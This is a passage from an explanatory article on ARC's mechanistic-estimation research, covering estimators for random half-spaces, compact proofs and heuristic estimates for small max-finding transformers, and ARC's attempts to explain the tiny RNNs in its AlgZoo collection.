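If we multiply this by h₂, the average is 1/4 + ρ/(2π). The exact formula has arcsin(ρ) in place of ρ, and the two are nearly equal when ρ is small. For ρ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.26592 and the true value is 0.26594, while the presumption of independence gives 0.25.

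Before multiplying by h₃, we again replace the function with the closest linear one, which is

1/4 + ρ₁₂/(2π) + (z₁ + z₂)/(2√(2π)),

where ρ₁₂ is the dot product of v₁ and v₂. Multiplying by h₃ and averaging gives

1/8 + (ρ₁₂ + ρ₁₃ + ρ₂₃)/(4π).

If all three dot products are 0.1, this estimate is 0.14887, compared with a true value of 0.14891 and an estimate of 0.125 if we assume independence. We can calculate it from the dot products between the v's alone, without testing any particular x.

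The approximation is worse for vectors that are far from perpendicular. If v₁ and v₂ point in opposite directions, ρ is −1 and the true probability is 0, but the linear method gives about 0.09. Such cases are extremely rare when n is large, because the dot product of two random vectors is typically about 1/√n. ARC requires the algorithm to match sampling only on average over random v's.

### The choice of degree and the Hermite basis

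ARC sets d to the largest integer for which n^d ≤ 1/ε². With n = 100, this makes d = 2 when competing with 10,000 samples and d = 3 when competing with a million. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has on the order of n^d coefficients, so this choice keeps the number of coefficients from outgrowing the number of samples.

The case of two vectors suggests why this is accurate enough. A polynomial of degree d omits terms in ρ^(d+1) and higher. Since ρ² averages 1/n, the square of the first omitted term is on the order of 1/n^(d+1). This is smaller than ε², because otherwise a higher d would have been allowed.

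The harder part is finding the polynomial quickly. To be as fast as sampling, the algorithm can use only about n/ε² operations per vector. Fitting the polynomial by ordinary linear regression takes about 1/ε⁴ operations, because the matrix has about 1/ε² rows and columns. With n = 100 and 10,000 samples, that is 100 million operations, and the limit is one million.

ARC solved this by writing the polynomials in the Hermite basis, which in one variable z begins 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z. These basis polynomials are uncorrelated when z is a standard Gaussian, unlike ordinary powers of z. If we drop a z³ term, for example, we have to adjust the coefficient of z to keep the best approximation. In the Hermite basis, we can drop the high-degree terms and leave the rest unchanged, and the average is the constant term.

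ARC gives the running time as on the order of k(log 1/ε)²/ε². This grows no faster than that of sampling unless 1/ε exceeds about 2^√n. For n = 100, that limit corresponds to about a million samples. ARC mainly cares about cases where 1/ε is at most a fixed power of n, which is below the limit when n is large.

ARC reports that the algorithm competes with sampling in theory and in practice, but its posts give no measured errors. In 2026, ARC shared the derivation in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, as internal notes its researchers had been using, because a paper might not follow for some time.

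### Deduction-projection estimators

Gabriel Wu calls methods of this type deduction-projection estimators. They alternate between deduction steps, which perform part of the calculation exactly, and projection steps, which replace the result with an approximation from a simpler family. Without the projections, the final answer would be exact, but the intermediate results could become too complicated to store.

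Covariance propagation is another example. After each layer, its projection step replaces the resulting distribution with the Gaussian that has the same means and covariances. In the half-space algorithm, the simpler family is low-degree polynomials.

These estimators often take no separate advice. Gabriel Wu suggests that the choice of simpler family serves as the advice, since a person who understands the problem makes that choice in advance. A universal estimator would have to receive that understanding as an argument.

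ARC also found a general way to choose the projection. Suppose we have multiplied some of the factors into a function g, and f is the product of the rest. The final answer is the average of f × g, so the projection only has to preserve the parts of g that affect this average. ARC treats f as a random function from a known distribution, finds the patterns that are strongest in f on average, and keeps the parts of g that match them. The strongest pattern left out determines the largest possible mean squared error. In the half-space problem, the patterns to keep are the low-degree polynomials.

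### Random formulas and permanents

The same approach works for other averages of products with random factors, such as the probability that a random input satisfies a k-CNF. A k-CNF is a logical formula that joins clauses with AND, where each clause joins k variables or their negations with OR. In a 3-CNF, a clause such as a OR b OR (NOT c) is false for one in eight settings of its variables. Under the presumption of independence, two clauses are therefore both true with probability (7/8)², or about 0.766.

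If the clauses share one variable and only one of them negates it, they can't both be false, and the probability that both are true falls to 0.75. If both negate it or neither does, the probability is about 0.781. The average of these two values is exactly (7/8)², so the independent estimate is correct on average over random negations but wrong for each such pair. ARC reports that its half-space algorithm and two algorithms for random 3-CNFs roughly match or outperform sampling, apart from logarithmic factors.

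In 2025 ARC also listed the permanents of random ±1 matrices among the problems it had solved, though it later described this case as trivial. The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of n! products. Here these products are uncorrelated, and each is 1 or −1 with mean 0. If we divide the permanent by n! and estimate the result as 0, the mean squared error is 1/n!. Averaging m randomly sampled products gives a mean squared error of about 1/m, so for a 10 × 10 matrix, sampling needs about 3.6 million draws to match the estimate of 0, which ignores the matrix.

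An estimator can thus match sampling at a given ε without using any information about the particular case. It can also do this for a rare event with probability p, because sampling does no better than an estimate of 0 until it has drawn about 1/p inputs. But the matching sampling principle must hold for every ε, including values small enough for sampling to detect the event, so an estimator can't always return 0.

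ARC then studied random matrices with entries of 0 and 1. Each product is 1 only if all n of its entries are 1, so products that share entries are positively correlated. ARC multiplies in one row at a time, as it does with half-spaces. Its method still trails sampling by more than logarithmic factors here, and ARC doesn't say by how much.

### General covariance and learned half-spaces

These solutions rely on the symmetry of the random factors. In the original half-space problem, each v is equally likely to point in any direction. The vectors could instead come from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. ARC believes it has solved this, apart from some details, when Σ = aI + bμμᵀ, where a and b are constants and I is the identity matrix. In this case, all directions perpendicular to μ are still equally likely. ARC has no solution for a general Σ.

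ARC also has none for half-spaces whose vectors come from training. It doesn't know whether the advice π could be learned alongside the vectors, or whether the setting is simple enough not to need it. Training could make the vectors depend on one another in ways that random vectors almost never do, so an algorithm that is accurate on average over random vectors might fail on trained ones. ARC nevertheless treats random cases, including randomly initialised networks, as the base case for its work on trained networks.

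ARC has proposed compression as a way to extend these methods. It would first look for an estimator that works whenever no program can quickly rebuild θ from a much shorter description. ARC hopes that methods for random parameters would work in this case. For any other θ, π would be the shorter description, and the estimator would work from π. For example, if the trained vectors clustered around a few directions, π could list those directions and how each vector differs from the nearest one. It is unclear whether an explaining algorithm could always find such a description given about as much time as training took.

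## A small transformer that finds the largest number

Unlike the vectors in the half-space problem, the weights of a trained network aren't random. Researchers have applied both proofs and a heuristic explanation to small transformers trained to output the largest of a few whole numbers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), from a project that ARC funded, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of these transformers. When the paper came out, ARC also released a heuristic estimate for a network of the same design.

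In the main experiments the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues chose four because it was the longest sequence for which they could feasibly check every input. They trained 151 networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences. On average, the networks gave the right answer on 99.92 per cent of all inputs.

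### How the network works

Each network has a single layer and about 8,300 weights. It turns every number into a list of 32 values and adds another list that represents the number's position. An attention head then compares the last number in the sequence with each of the four numbers, including itself, and gives each a score s. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

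wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃) + e^(s₄)).

The head uses these weights to average the information from the four positions. The network then adds a direct contribution from the last number to get a total for each of the 64 possible answers, and outputs the answer with the highest total.

Gross and colleagues examined products of the trained networks' weight matrices to work out what the networks do. A number's score barely depends on its position or on the last number in the sequence. The score rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by one, so each number gets about e^1.24, or 3.4, times the weight of the number one smaller. The head then copies what it has read. On average, a number raises its own total by about 21.7 more than it raises the total of another answer.

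In the sequence 12, 40, 39, 7, almost all the weight goes to 40 and 39, which get about 77.5 and 22.5 per cent. With the average figures above, 40 leads 39 by 21.7 × (0.775 − 0.225), or about 12. If the other three numbers are all 39, the lead shrinks to about 1.5. The direct contribution from the last number, typically about 2.5 in size, could then produce a wrong answer. Copying is also unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but all four numbers are that small in only about one sequence in 7,000.

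### Shortening the proof

Each proof uses a program that takes a network's weights and counts the sequences on which it can show that the network is right, treating all others as failures. The proof consists of a mathematical argument that the program never overcounts and a record of the program's run, so its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Gross and colleagues estimate that the brute-force version takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

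A shorter proof uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average, which is usually most extreme when the weight is concentrated on the most extreme value. Roughly speaking, the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on every related sequence containing only the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other number. For 12, 40, 31, 7, these include 12, 40, 12, 7 and 31, 40, 31, 7. The number of cases grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴, so this is called the "cubic" proof. Since position barely matters, the program assumes the worst order instead of checking each one. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy on average.

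The "subcubic" proofs avoid going through every combination of three numbers. Because larger numbers get more weight whatever the last number is, the program can group together all numbers far enough below the largest. It assumes that the whole group interferes with the answer as badly as its worst member could. If a number is too close to the largest for the group, the program may have to count the sequence as a failure. It also assumes that the last number makes the worst direct contribution any number could make in that position. These steps cut the work by another factor of 16, but the guarantee falls to 70.2 per cent.

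Taking the worst case of each part separately can be too pessimistic. If one part contributes y and another contributes −y, with y between 0 and 10, the sum is always 0, but adding the two minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues narrow this gap by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the subcubic guarantee would be only 34.9 per cent.

Some of the subcubic proofs also simplify the table of attention scores, in which one pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. That pattern depends almost entirely on the size of the number read. The program can calculate it exactly and bound the rest. This makes the computation needed to check attention grow more slowly as networks get larger, but saves none at this size. The program still has to calculate the full table that describes copying, because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound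 it with less computation.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, with one main attention pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with the attention matrices kept separate | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

Gross and colleagues also count how many free parameters each proof leaves unexplained. Brute force leaves about 2³⁰, because it treats the 64 totals for each of the 64⁴ sequences as separate facts. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, roughly the number of entries in its program's five lookup tables.

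The cubic proof also works on sequences too long for brute force. For networks that read 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4 per cent accuracy.

### Small errors in the worst case

The last two rows of the table differ because of weights that hardly affect the network. Its attention scores come from multiplying four matrices together. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, multiplying out these remainders shows that they change the difference between any two scores by less than 1.85. On the same scale, the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7. (This is the 1.24 from above multiplied by √32, because the network divides the scores by √32 before the softmax.)

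A shorter proof has to avoid multiplying the remainders together, so it bounds their product using properties of the separate matrices. One way is to find the most that each of the four matrices can stretch any vector and multiply the four figures. This gives a bound of 43, which would allow the remainders to outweigh a gap of six between two numbers. The Frobenius norm, a measure of matrix size that takes less computation, gives a bound of 2,732, which would allow them to far outweigh even the gap between 0 and 63.

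Gross and colleagues devised a method that gives a bound of 5.7 if some of the matrices are multiplied together first, and 97 if all four stay separate. A bound of 97 is equivalent to a gap of about 14 between the largest number and the others. Only about 39 per cent of random sequences have a gap that large, which is consistent with the guarantee of 31.6 per cent.

The bounds are so loose because they assume all errors point in the most harmful direction. The sum of 32 errors of size 0.1 with random signs is typically about 0.6 in size, but a bound based only on their sizes must be 3.2. The excess grows with each matrix multiplication, because each one repeats such sums.

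We could avoid this if we knew why the errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many networks the cancellation has no short explanation that a person could understand. They call these compounding errors a key obstacle to their approach and suggest replacing worst-case bounds with the kind of heuristic argument that Christiano and colleagues proposed.

### Gabriel Wu's estimate

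Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, made such an argument for a transformer that picks the largest of ten different numbers from 1 to 64. He estimated its soft accuracy, the average probability that it gives to the right answer. (A second softmax turns the 64 totals into probabilities.) His method goes through the network's calculation once for each possible largest number v:

1. Fix the last number in the sequence, and work out how the attention scores of v and of a randomly chosen other number are distributed.
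2. Convert the scores into weights. The weight on v is X/(X + Y₁ + … + Y₉), where X and the Ys are the exponentials of the scores. Treat all ten as independent, then average over the last number.
3. Estimate the total for each of the 64 answers by adding the contributions of v, of the nine other numbers and of the direct path, as if these were independent.
4. Convert the totals into a probability for v, again assuming independence.

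The overall estimate is the average over v. To keep the calculation short, Gabriel Wu represents each distribution by ten values, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. To combine two distributions, he calculates a result for each of the 100 pairs of values, sorts the results and averages them in groups of ten.

Step 1 is exact apart from this rounding, but the later steps ignore some of the ways the quantities depend on each other. For example, the weights must add up to 1, so if one number gets more weight, the others get less. A larger number also gets more weight and adds to a different total, but step 3 treats these two effects as unrelated.

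ARC describes the method as roughly mirroring the cubic proof, and the computation it needs also grows with the cube of the number of possible values. The cubic proof assumes that the positions are in the worst order, and the subcubic proof assumes the worst direct contribution. Gabriel Wu instead estimates how these small effects vary over random sequences, so an unlucky combination counts only as often as it would occur if its parts were independent.

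For a network trained long after it had reached high accuracy, he estimated a soft accuracy of 0.99992 in about three seconds. The measured value was 0.99990. The most comparable proofs are those of Gross and colleagues, whose networks also read ten numbers. These networks were 99.88 per cent accurate. The cubic proof guaranteed 91.4 per cent, and the subcubic proof 67.4 per cent.

The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. Gross and colleagues count right answers instead of averaging probabilities, and they allow repeated numbers. Only about 48 per cent of random ten-number sequences have no repeats, so Gabriel Wu's test leaves out more than half of their inputs. Repeats can be especially hard for the network, as the example with three 39s showed. But these differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap between the nearly exact estimate and the guarantee, which is eight points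 too low.

He also tested the method on 100 networks that he made less accurate by adding random noise to every weight. His estimates broadly followed the measured accuracies but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more than ten values per distribution consistently lowered the estimates, so rounding may explain part of the error.

With 400 random inputs, sampling would do at least as well, because its typical error would be at most 2.5 points. Gabriel Wu wrote his draft before ARC adopted the matching sampling principle, and he didn't compare the two methods at equal running time.

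The draft also leaves open how good an explanation this is. Gabriel Wu hadn't calculated its total surprise, but strongly suspected that it exceeded the number of bits used to select the network, which he put at roughly the number of parameters. The method calculates the accuracy from tables that contain the pattern of attention favouring large numbers, without ever stating that pattern explicitly.

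### An estimate or a guarantee

The cubic proof allows for a failure rate of nearly 5 per cent, about 60 times the network's actual rate, so it is too loose to rule out rare failures. Gabriel Wu's estimate for the highly accurate network implies a failure rate of 0.008 per cent, compared with the measured 0.010 per cent. His estimates for the noisy networks were also too optimistic on average. A valid lower bound on accuracy can't be too optimistic. If someone adjusted the weights so that several small effects lined up on certain inputs, the estimator could miss the resulting failures because it treats those effects as independent. The proof's guarantee for the altered network might be weaker, but it would still be valid.

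ARC accepts this loss because it expects guarantees for large networks to be too weak to be useful. It hopes to make heuristic explanations reliable by searching thoroughly for structure. The fall from 95 to 32 per cent in a one-layer network supports ARC's worry about proofs, but it doesn't show that the search would find every important connection. Gabriel Wu's estimator doesn't include such a search.

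Gross and colleagues agree that whether their approach can scale is an open question. They reply that a loose bound shows a gap in our understanding of the network, so better understanding should lead to better proofs. Among proofs of the same type, they found that guarantees were generally tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to the single pattern in the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, where tighter bounds indicate more accurate explanations and shorter proofs indicate simpler ones.

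The disagreement therefore depends on whether the remaining noise has a short explanation. In one later case, part of a network that researchers had treated as a black box did have one. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers a and b and output the remainder after division by 59. These networks contain a layer of ReLU neurons, which the networks that find the largest number lack. Earlier researchers had checked what this layer does by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron contributes something like the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and that together the neurons approximate the integral

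∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. The standard error bound for such sums depends on how the rectangles are spaced, which one can read from the weights. Yip and colleagues could therefore obtain a non-vacuous bound (here, a relative error below 100 per cent) without running the layer on all 59² pairs of inputs.

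A proof can also help choose between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways, but neither explanation led to a useful guarantee. A program using the paper's new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, and ran three times as fast as brute force. The program takes the explanation as advice, but its bound must be valid even if the advice is false, which is not required of the estimator in ARC's matching sampling principle.

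People had to work out each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate the work with a crosscoder, a model trained to describe the activity in all of a network's layers with one shared set of features. The proof bounds the error layer by layer. It multiplies the bound so far by the most that the next layer could amplify any error, then adds the new error from describing that layer with features. If each of ten layers could double an error, the bound would have to allow an error at the start to grow 1,024-fold.

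Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. In a small language model that writes stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30 per cent of a neuron's total feature input. Penalising such overlaps while training the crosscoder raised this share to 60 per cent, and the crosscoder still reproduced the model's activity almost as well. This makes it easier to approximate each neuron with one feature. However, *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports non-vacuous bounds only within single layers of ReLU neurons. For the whole language model, the error terms are still too large for the proof to guarantee anything about its performance.

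## Tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks

The transformers that find the largest number have thousands of weights. In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of even smaller trained networks, which ARC mostly can't explain. AlgZoo contains four families of transformers and recurrent neural networks (RNNs) with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Each family is trained on one simple algorithmic task.

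ARC has spent by far the most time on a family of RNNs that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. An RNN reads a sequence one number at a time. After each number, it updates a short list of values called the hidden state, using the same weights at every step. For a sequence x₀, …, xₙ₋₁, the calculation is

h₀ = 0,
hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W hₜ + U xₜ),
scores = V hₙ,

where U brings in the new number, W carries over the old hidden state and V turns the final state into a score for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. With d neurons there are d + d² + nd weights. Training minimised a loss that penalises giving the right position a low probability, plus a small penalty on large weights.

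ARC counts a mechanistic estimate of a trained network's loss as an explanation of the network. Here it instead estimates a closely related quantity, the network's accuracy on sequences of numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian.

ARC judges such estimates by their total surprise and by their error compared with sampling that uses the same amount of compute. Full understanding requires the total surprise to be as low as the number of bits of optimisation. ARC now concentrates on matching sampling, which it generally considers easier than full understanding.

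### Two numbers and ten weights

The smallest network ARC discusses has two neurons. It reads two numbers, x and then y, and picks the second-largest, which is the smaller one. It is wrong on about one input in 13,000.

Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant doesn't change what a ReLU network computes. ARC uses this to give the two neurons, which we can call A and B, input weights of exactly +1 and −1. If x is positive, A equals x after the first step and B equals 0. After the second step,

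A = ReLU(y − px),
B = ReLU(rx − y),

where p and r are the sizes of two of the four recurrent weights (the entries of W). The trained weights satisfy p ≤ 1 ≤ r. Let Δ be the score of the second position minus the score of the first. From the signs of the output weights, Δ = βB − αA for some positive α and β. The network picks the second number when Δ is positive and the first when it is negative.

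Which neurons are active depends on y:

| Region (x > 0) | Active neurons | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| y above rx | A | α(px − y) |
| y between px and rx | A and B | (αp + βr)x − (α + β)y |
| y below px | B | β(rx − y) |

In the top region y is larger than x and Δ is negative, so the network correctly picks x. In the bottom region y is smaller and Δ is positive, which is also correct. The network can only make mistakes in the middle region, where Δ changes sign at

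y = x (αp + βr)/(α + β).

This would be exactly the line y = x if the fraction were 1. In the trained network, the fraction differs from 1 by about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). Three more regions cover negative x and work the same way with the other two recurrent weights.

A pair of independent Gaussian numbers is equally likely to point in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the share of directions between the network's boundary and the line y = x. A change of 1/2,048 in the slope turns the line by about 1/4,096 of a radian. This happens for both positive and negative x, so the total is 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π, or about one input in 13,000. The measured rate is very close to this. ARC's estimate needs a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

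Given the estimate, the accuracy is almost unsurprising, so nearly all of the total surprise comes from the checks the estimate relies on. ARC counts 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each recurrent weight is larger or smaller than 1. It adds 4 bits for whether x or y has the larger coefficient in each of the four outer regions, and 22 bits for the two middle regions, where the coefficients must match to within one part in 2¹¹. The total is about 40 bits.

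Four of these bits seem to be counted twice. In the outer regions, the ratio of the two coefficients is the size of one recurrent weight, such as p or r, which the first set of checks has already compared with 1. Removing these four bits leaves about 36. ARC concludes that it fully understands this network, because training probably had to make the coefficients in the middle regions almost equal. ARC has not separately counted the bits of optimisation, so the match is only plausible.

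The analysis also leads to a version of the network that is right on every input. In this version, every weight is 1 or −1, so A becomes ReLU(y − x) and B becomes ReLU(x − y). Given 3 and then 5, A is 2 and B is 0, so the network picks the first number.

### Three numbers and 32 weights

Checking every region is feasible when there are only six, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, and each region needs its own checks. For longer sequences, the total surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is an upper limit on the bits of optimisation. The running time would also grow too fast to compete with sampling.

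The next network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC still works through regions, but uses approximate symmetries of the network to avoid repeating similar calculations. In the perfect two-number network, for example, negating both inputs swaps the values of A and B and reverses the sign of Δ, so the three regions for negative x mirror the three for positive x, and one set of calculations covers both. The three-number task has a similar symmetry, because the second-largest of three numbers is the middle one and stays in the middle when all three are negated.

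A trained network has such symmetries only approximately, so treating them as exact saves computation but introduces errors. Notes by Jacob Hilton give two estimates of the accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. An estimate for a single network could be close by luck, so ARC tested them by adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. The method roughly matched sampling.

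Sampling is hard to beat here because running the network takes so little computation. One run takes 56 multiplications, so 1,000 runs take 56,000 and typically estimate the accuracy to within 0.4 percentage points.

ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than for the smaller one. This network is the largest in AlgZoo for which ARC makes this claim. ARC again used its analysis to build a better version by hand, which is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

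### Ten numbers and 432 weights

The third network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3 per cent accurate. It has too many regions to examine individually, even using symmetries, so ARC instead looked for neurons whose values have a simple meaning.

It started with neurons 2 and 4, which receive almost nothing from the other 14. After rescaling, their weights are close to 0, 1 or −1, and each new number x updates them roughly as follows:

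new neuron 2 = neuron 2 + neuron 4,
new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

Neuron 2 contains the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 contains the amount by which the latest one exceeded it. Their sum is always the largest number so far (or 0 if all have been negative).

Neurons 6, 7 and 1 build on this pair:

new neuron 6 = ReLU(neuron 2 − x),
new neuron 7 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x),
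new neuron 1 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 + neuron 6 − neuron 7 − x).

The right-hand sides use the values from the previous step. For the sequence 3, 5, 2, 1, the idealised values are:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Adding the latest number, 1, to the last row gives 5 for neurons 6 and 7, and 3 for neuron 1. Neuron 7 gives the maximum of the whole sequence, neuron 6 gives the maximum without the second-to-last number, and neuron 1 gives the maximum without the third-to-last number. Leaving out the third-to-last number lowers the maximum from 5 to 3, so that number is 5, the largest, and the second-largest is 3.

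ARC extended this pattern into a hand-built network that uses 22 neurons to form all ten of these leave-one-out maximums and is right 99 per cent of the time. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't be a copy of the hand-built one. Leave-one-out maximums also don't solve the whole task. They give the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest, but the network has to output the position of the second-largest.

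Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in its own design. It also didn't work out how the approximations in its account of the first five neurons affect the answer. ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, and the explanation is incomplete by ARC's definition.

| Weights | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of ARC's version | Estimate compared with sampling |
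|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.992% | 100% | Much more efficient |
| 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | About equal |
| 432 | 95.3% | 99% | No adequate estimate |

ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on the 432-parameter network. One run of this network takes about 2,600 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 26 million. With that many runs, sampling typically estimates the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method has to do as well on average over noisy copies of the network, or preferably over networks trained from different random seeds. ARC would consider success on this network a major research breakthrough, and likewise for most of the larger networks in AlgZoo.

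### Departures from the tidy algorithm

An explanation consisting only of ARC's hand-built algorithm would overestimate the accuracy of all three networks. For the largest, it would predict an error rate of 1 per cent, but the true rate is 4.7 per cent. Most of the errors come from differences between the trained weights and those of the hand-built algorithm.

Small differences can build up over a sequence. Suppose the two weights leading into neuron 2 were 0.95 instead of 1. The stored maximum would then shrink by 5 per cent whenever a smaller number arrived, so an initial 2 would fall to about 1.26 after nine more numbers. A later 1.5 would wrongly count as a new maximum. The error would carry over to neurons 6, 7 and 1, which is why ARC finds the approximations less reliable for neurons further along the chain.

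Training adjusts the weights together, so these differences can cancel each other out. Treating them as random noise and estimating their average effect, as with the random vectors in the half-space problem, could miss this. In the two-number network, for example, the boundary depends on a weighted average of p and r, and only the average has to be close to 1. If α and β are equal, p = 0.8 and r = 1.2 give exactly the right boundary. If p stayed at 0.8 but r were 1, the average would be 0.9, and the network would be wrong on about one input in 120 even if it made no mistakes for negative x.

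Someone who knew only that each weight was within 20 per cent of 1, and assumed that the differences from 1 were independent, would expect far too many errors. The explanation has to state that the differences cancel, which takes 22 of its roughly 36 bits. A network with 16 neurons and ten steps could have many such relationships, and nobody has a systematic way to find them.

### Attempts at the challenge

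Two readers of ARC's post soon published partial analyses of the 432-parameter network. The first studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, and found that the input each receives from the previous hidden state is close to

a(δ) M + b(δ) max(S, 0).

Here M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest so far, and δ is the number of steps since M appeared. The coefficients a and b differ between neurons. ARC's account of neuron 6 is a special case in which the input is S if M has just appeared, and M otherwise.

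The formula accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variance in the activity the reader measured, and about 95 per cent on some subsets. The reader acknowledged that the explanation was far from complete by ARC's standards. It left out most of the neurons and the way the network tracks the second-largest number's position, and only partly explained how the weights produce the pattern.

The other reader, Martin Keane, looked at how the network encodes positions and found that the hidden state follows a spiral as the network reads more numbers, so its angle can act as a clock. The output weights convert this angle into scores for the ten positions. A second pattern, about a quarter as large, shifts the answer depending on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

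Switching off almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, so the 11 neurons that ARC couldn't explain are not just noise around a simpler algorithm.

Another participant asked Keane to turn his analysis into a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then noticed that after a large input, the neurons switch on and off in a fairly stable order. Given that order, one can determine whether each ReLU passes its input on unchanged or returns zero at each step, and so combine the remaining steps into a single matrix. He calculated this matrix for each possible pair of positions of the two largest numbers. Three patterns account for 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in the scores when the largest number comes first, and a single pattern accounts for 87 to 93 per cent when it comes second.

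This is closer to what ARC wants because it uses the weights directly, but it doesn't yet estimate accuracy. Keane's calculation includes only the two largest numbers. He had found earlier that setting the other eight to zero raises the network's accuracy to 100 per cent, so the errors must come from interference by the eight numbers his calculation leaves out.

### Small networks or large ones

ARC published AlgZoo while interpretability researchers were debating whether to aim for a complete understanding of networks (the ambitious approach) or for insights that are already useful (the pragmatic approach). ARC argues that even the ambitious researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partially understanding extremely complex ones. Previous attempts at full understanding include studies of networks that check whether brackets are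 balanced and networks that do modular addition. ARC doesn't think these studies bring the field close to explaining AlgZoo's networks by ARC's standards.

Its main argument is that researchers probably need to find networks with a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can completely understand language models with billions. Language models can also perform the AlgZoo tasks, so a complete explanation of a language model would have to cover how it does them. If tiny networks turn out to be intractable, it is better to learn that early.

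Tiny networks also make mistakes in an explanation easier to detect, because researchers can measure the network's true accuracy to any desired precision and compare it with the estimate. A written description of what part of a language model does has no such reference value, and even an expert's description can be incomplete.

A researcher who wants to improve a current language model, or catch a particular kind of failure, may reasonably prefer partial understanding. Knowing that an internal pattern appears when a model writes insecure code could be useful even if the rest of the model is unexplained. This work is becoming easier to automate. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes AI agents that look for features, or meaningful patterns of activity, in Google's Gemma-2 language models. In one loop, the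 agents group prompts by the activity they cause and search for features that distinguish the groups. In another, they propose competing explanations of a feature and test them with new prompts. The agents can work on a model millions of times larger than the 432-parameter RNN, but they explain individual features and don't estimate the model's loss.

Tiny networks may also be a poor guide to large ones. The 432-parameter RNN has to do its whole task with 16 neurons and appears to need all of them. A larger network might have room to separate its functions, which could make some parts of it easier to explain. Even if a language model can find the second-largest of ten numbers, it may use a very different method from the RNN's, so explaining the RNN is at most practice for explaining the language model. There is little evidence either way, because nobody has explained a large enough network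 to ARC's standard.

Large models have also memorised huge numbers of facts that no elegant algorithm could account for. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the hope of handling these facts by training the explanation in the same way as the model. The model learned that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" without deriving this from anything else, so the explanation could take it as given to the same extent. This would require a suitable loss function for explanations, which the AlgZoo analyses don't provide because people worked them out by hand.

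ARC regards this hand analysis as a warm-up. It wants an algorithm that produces estimates without a person interpreting each neuron. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. It expects that even the 432-parameter network will need a mostly algorithmic method that combines features like the leave-one-out maximums with calculations over regions.

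The value of a partial explanation depends on its purpose. The unexplained parts of a model may not matter to a developer who wants to know whether it represents a certain concept, but they can matter more than everything that has been explained when the aim is to estimate how often the model will fail, as they do in the 432-parameter network. Estimating failure rates doesn't require full understanding in ARC's sense, though. An estimate that matched sampling could still leave a great deal of surprise, and ARC thinks that even partial success at estimating rare failures could be useful. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet".

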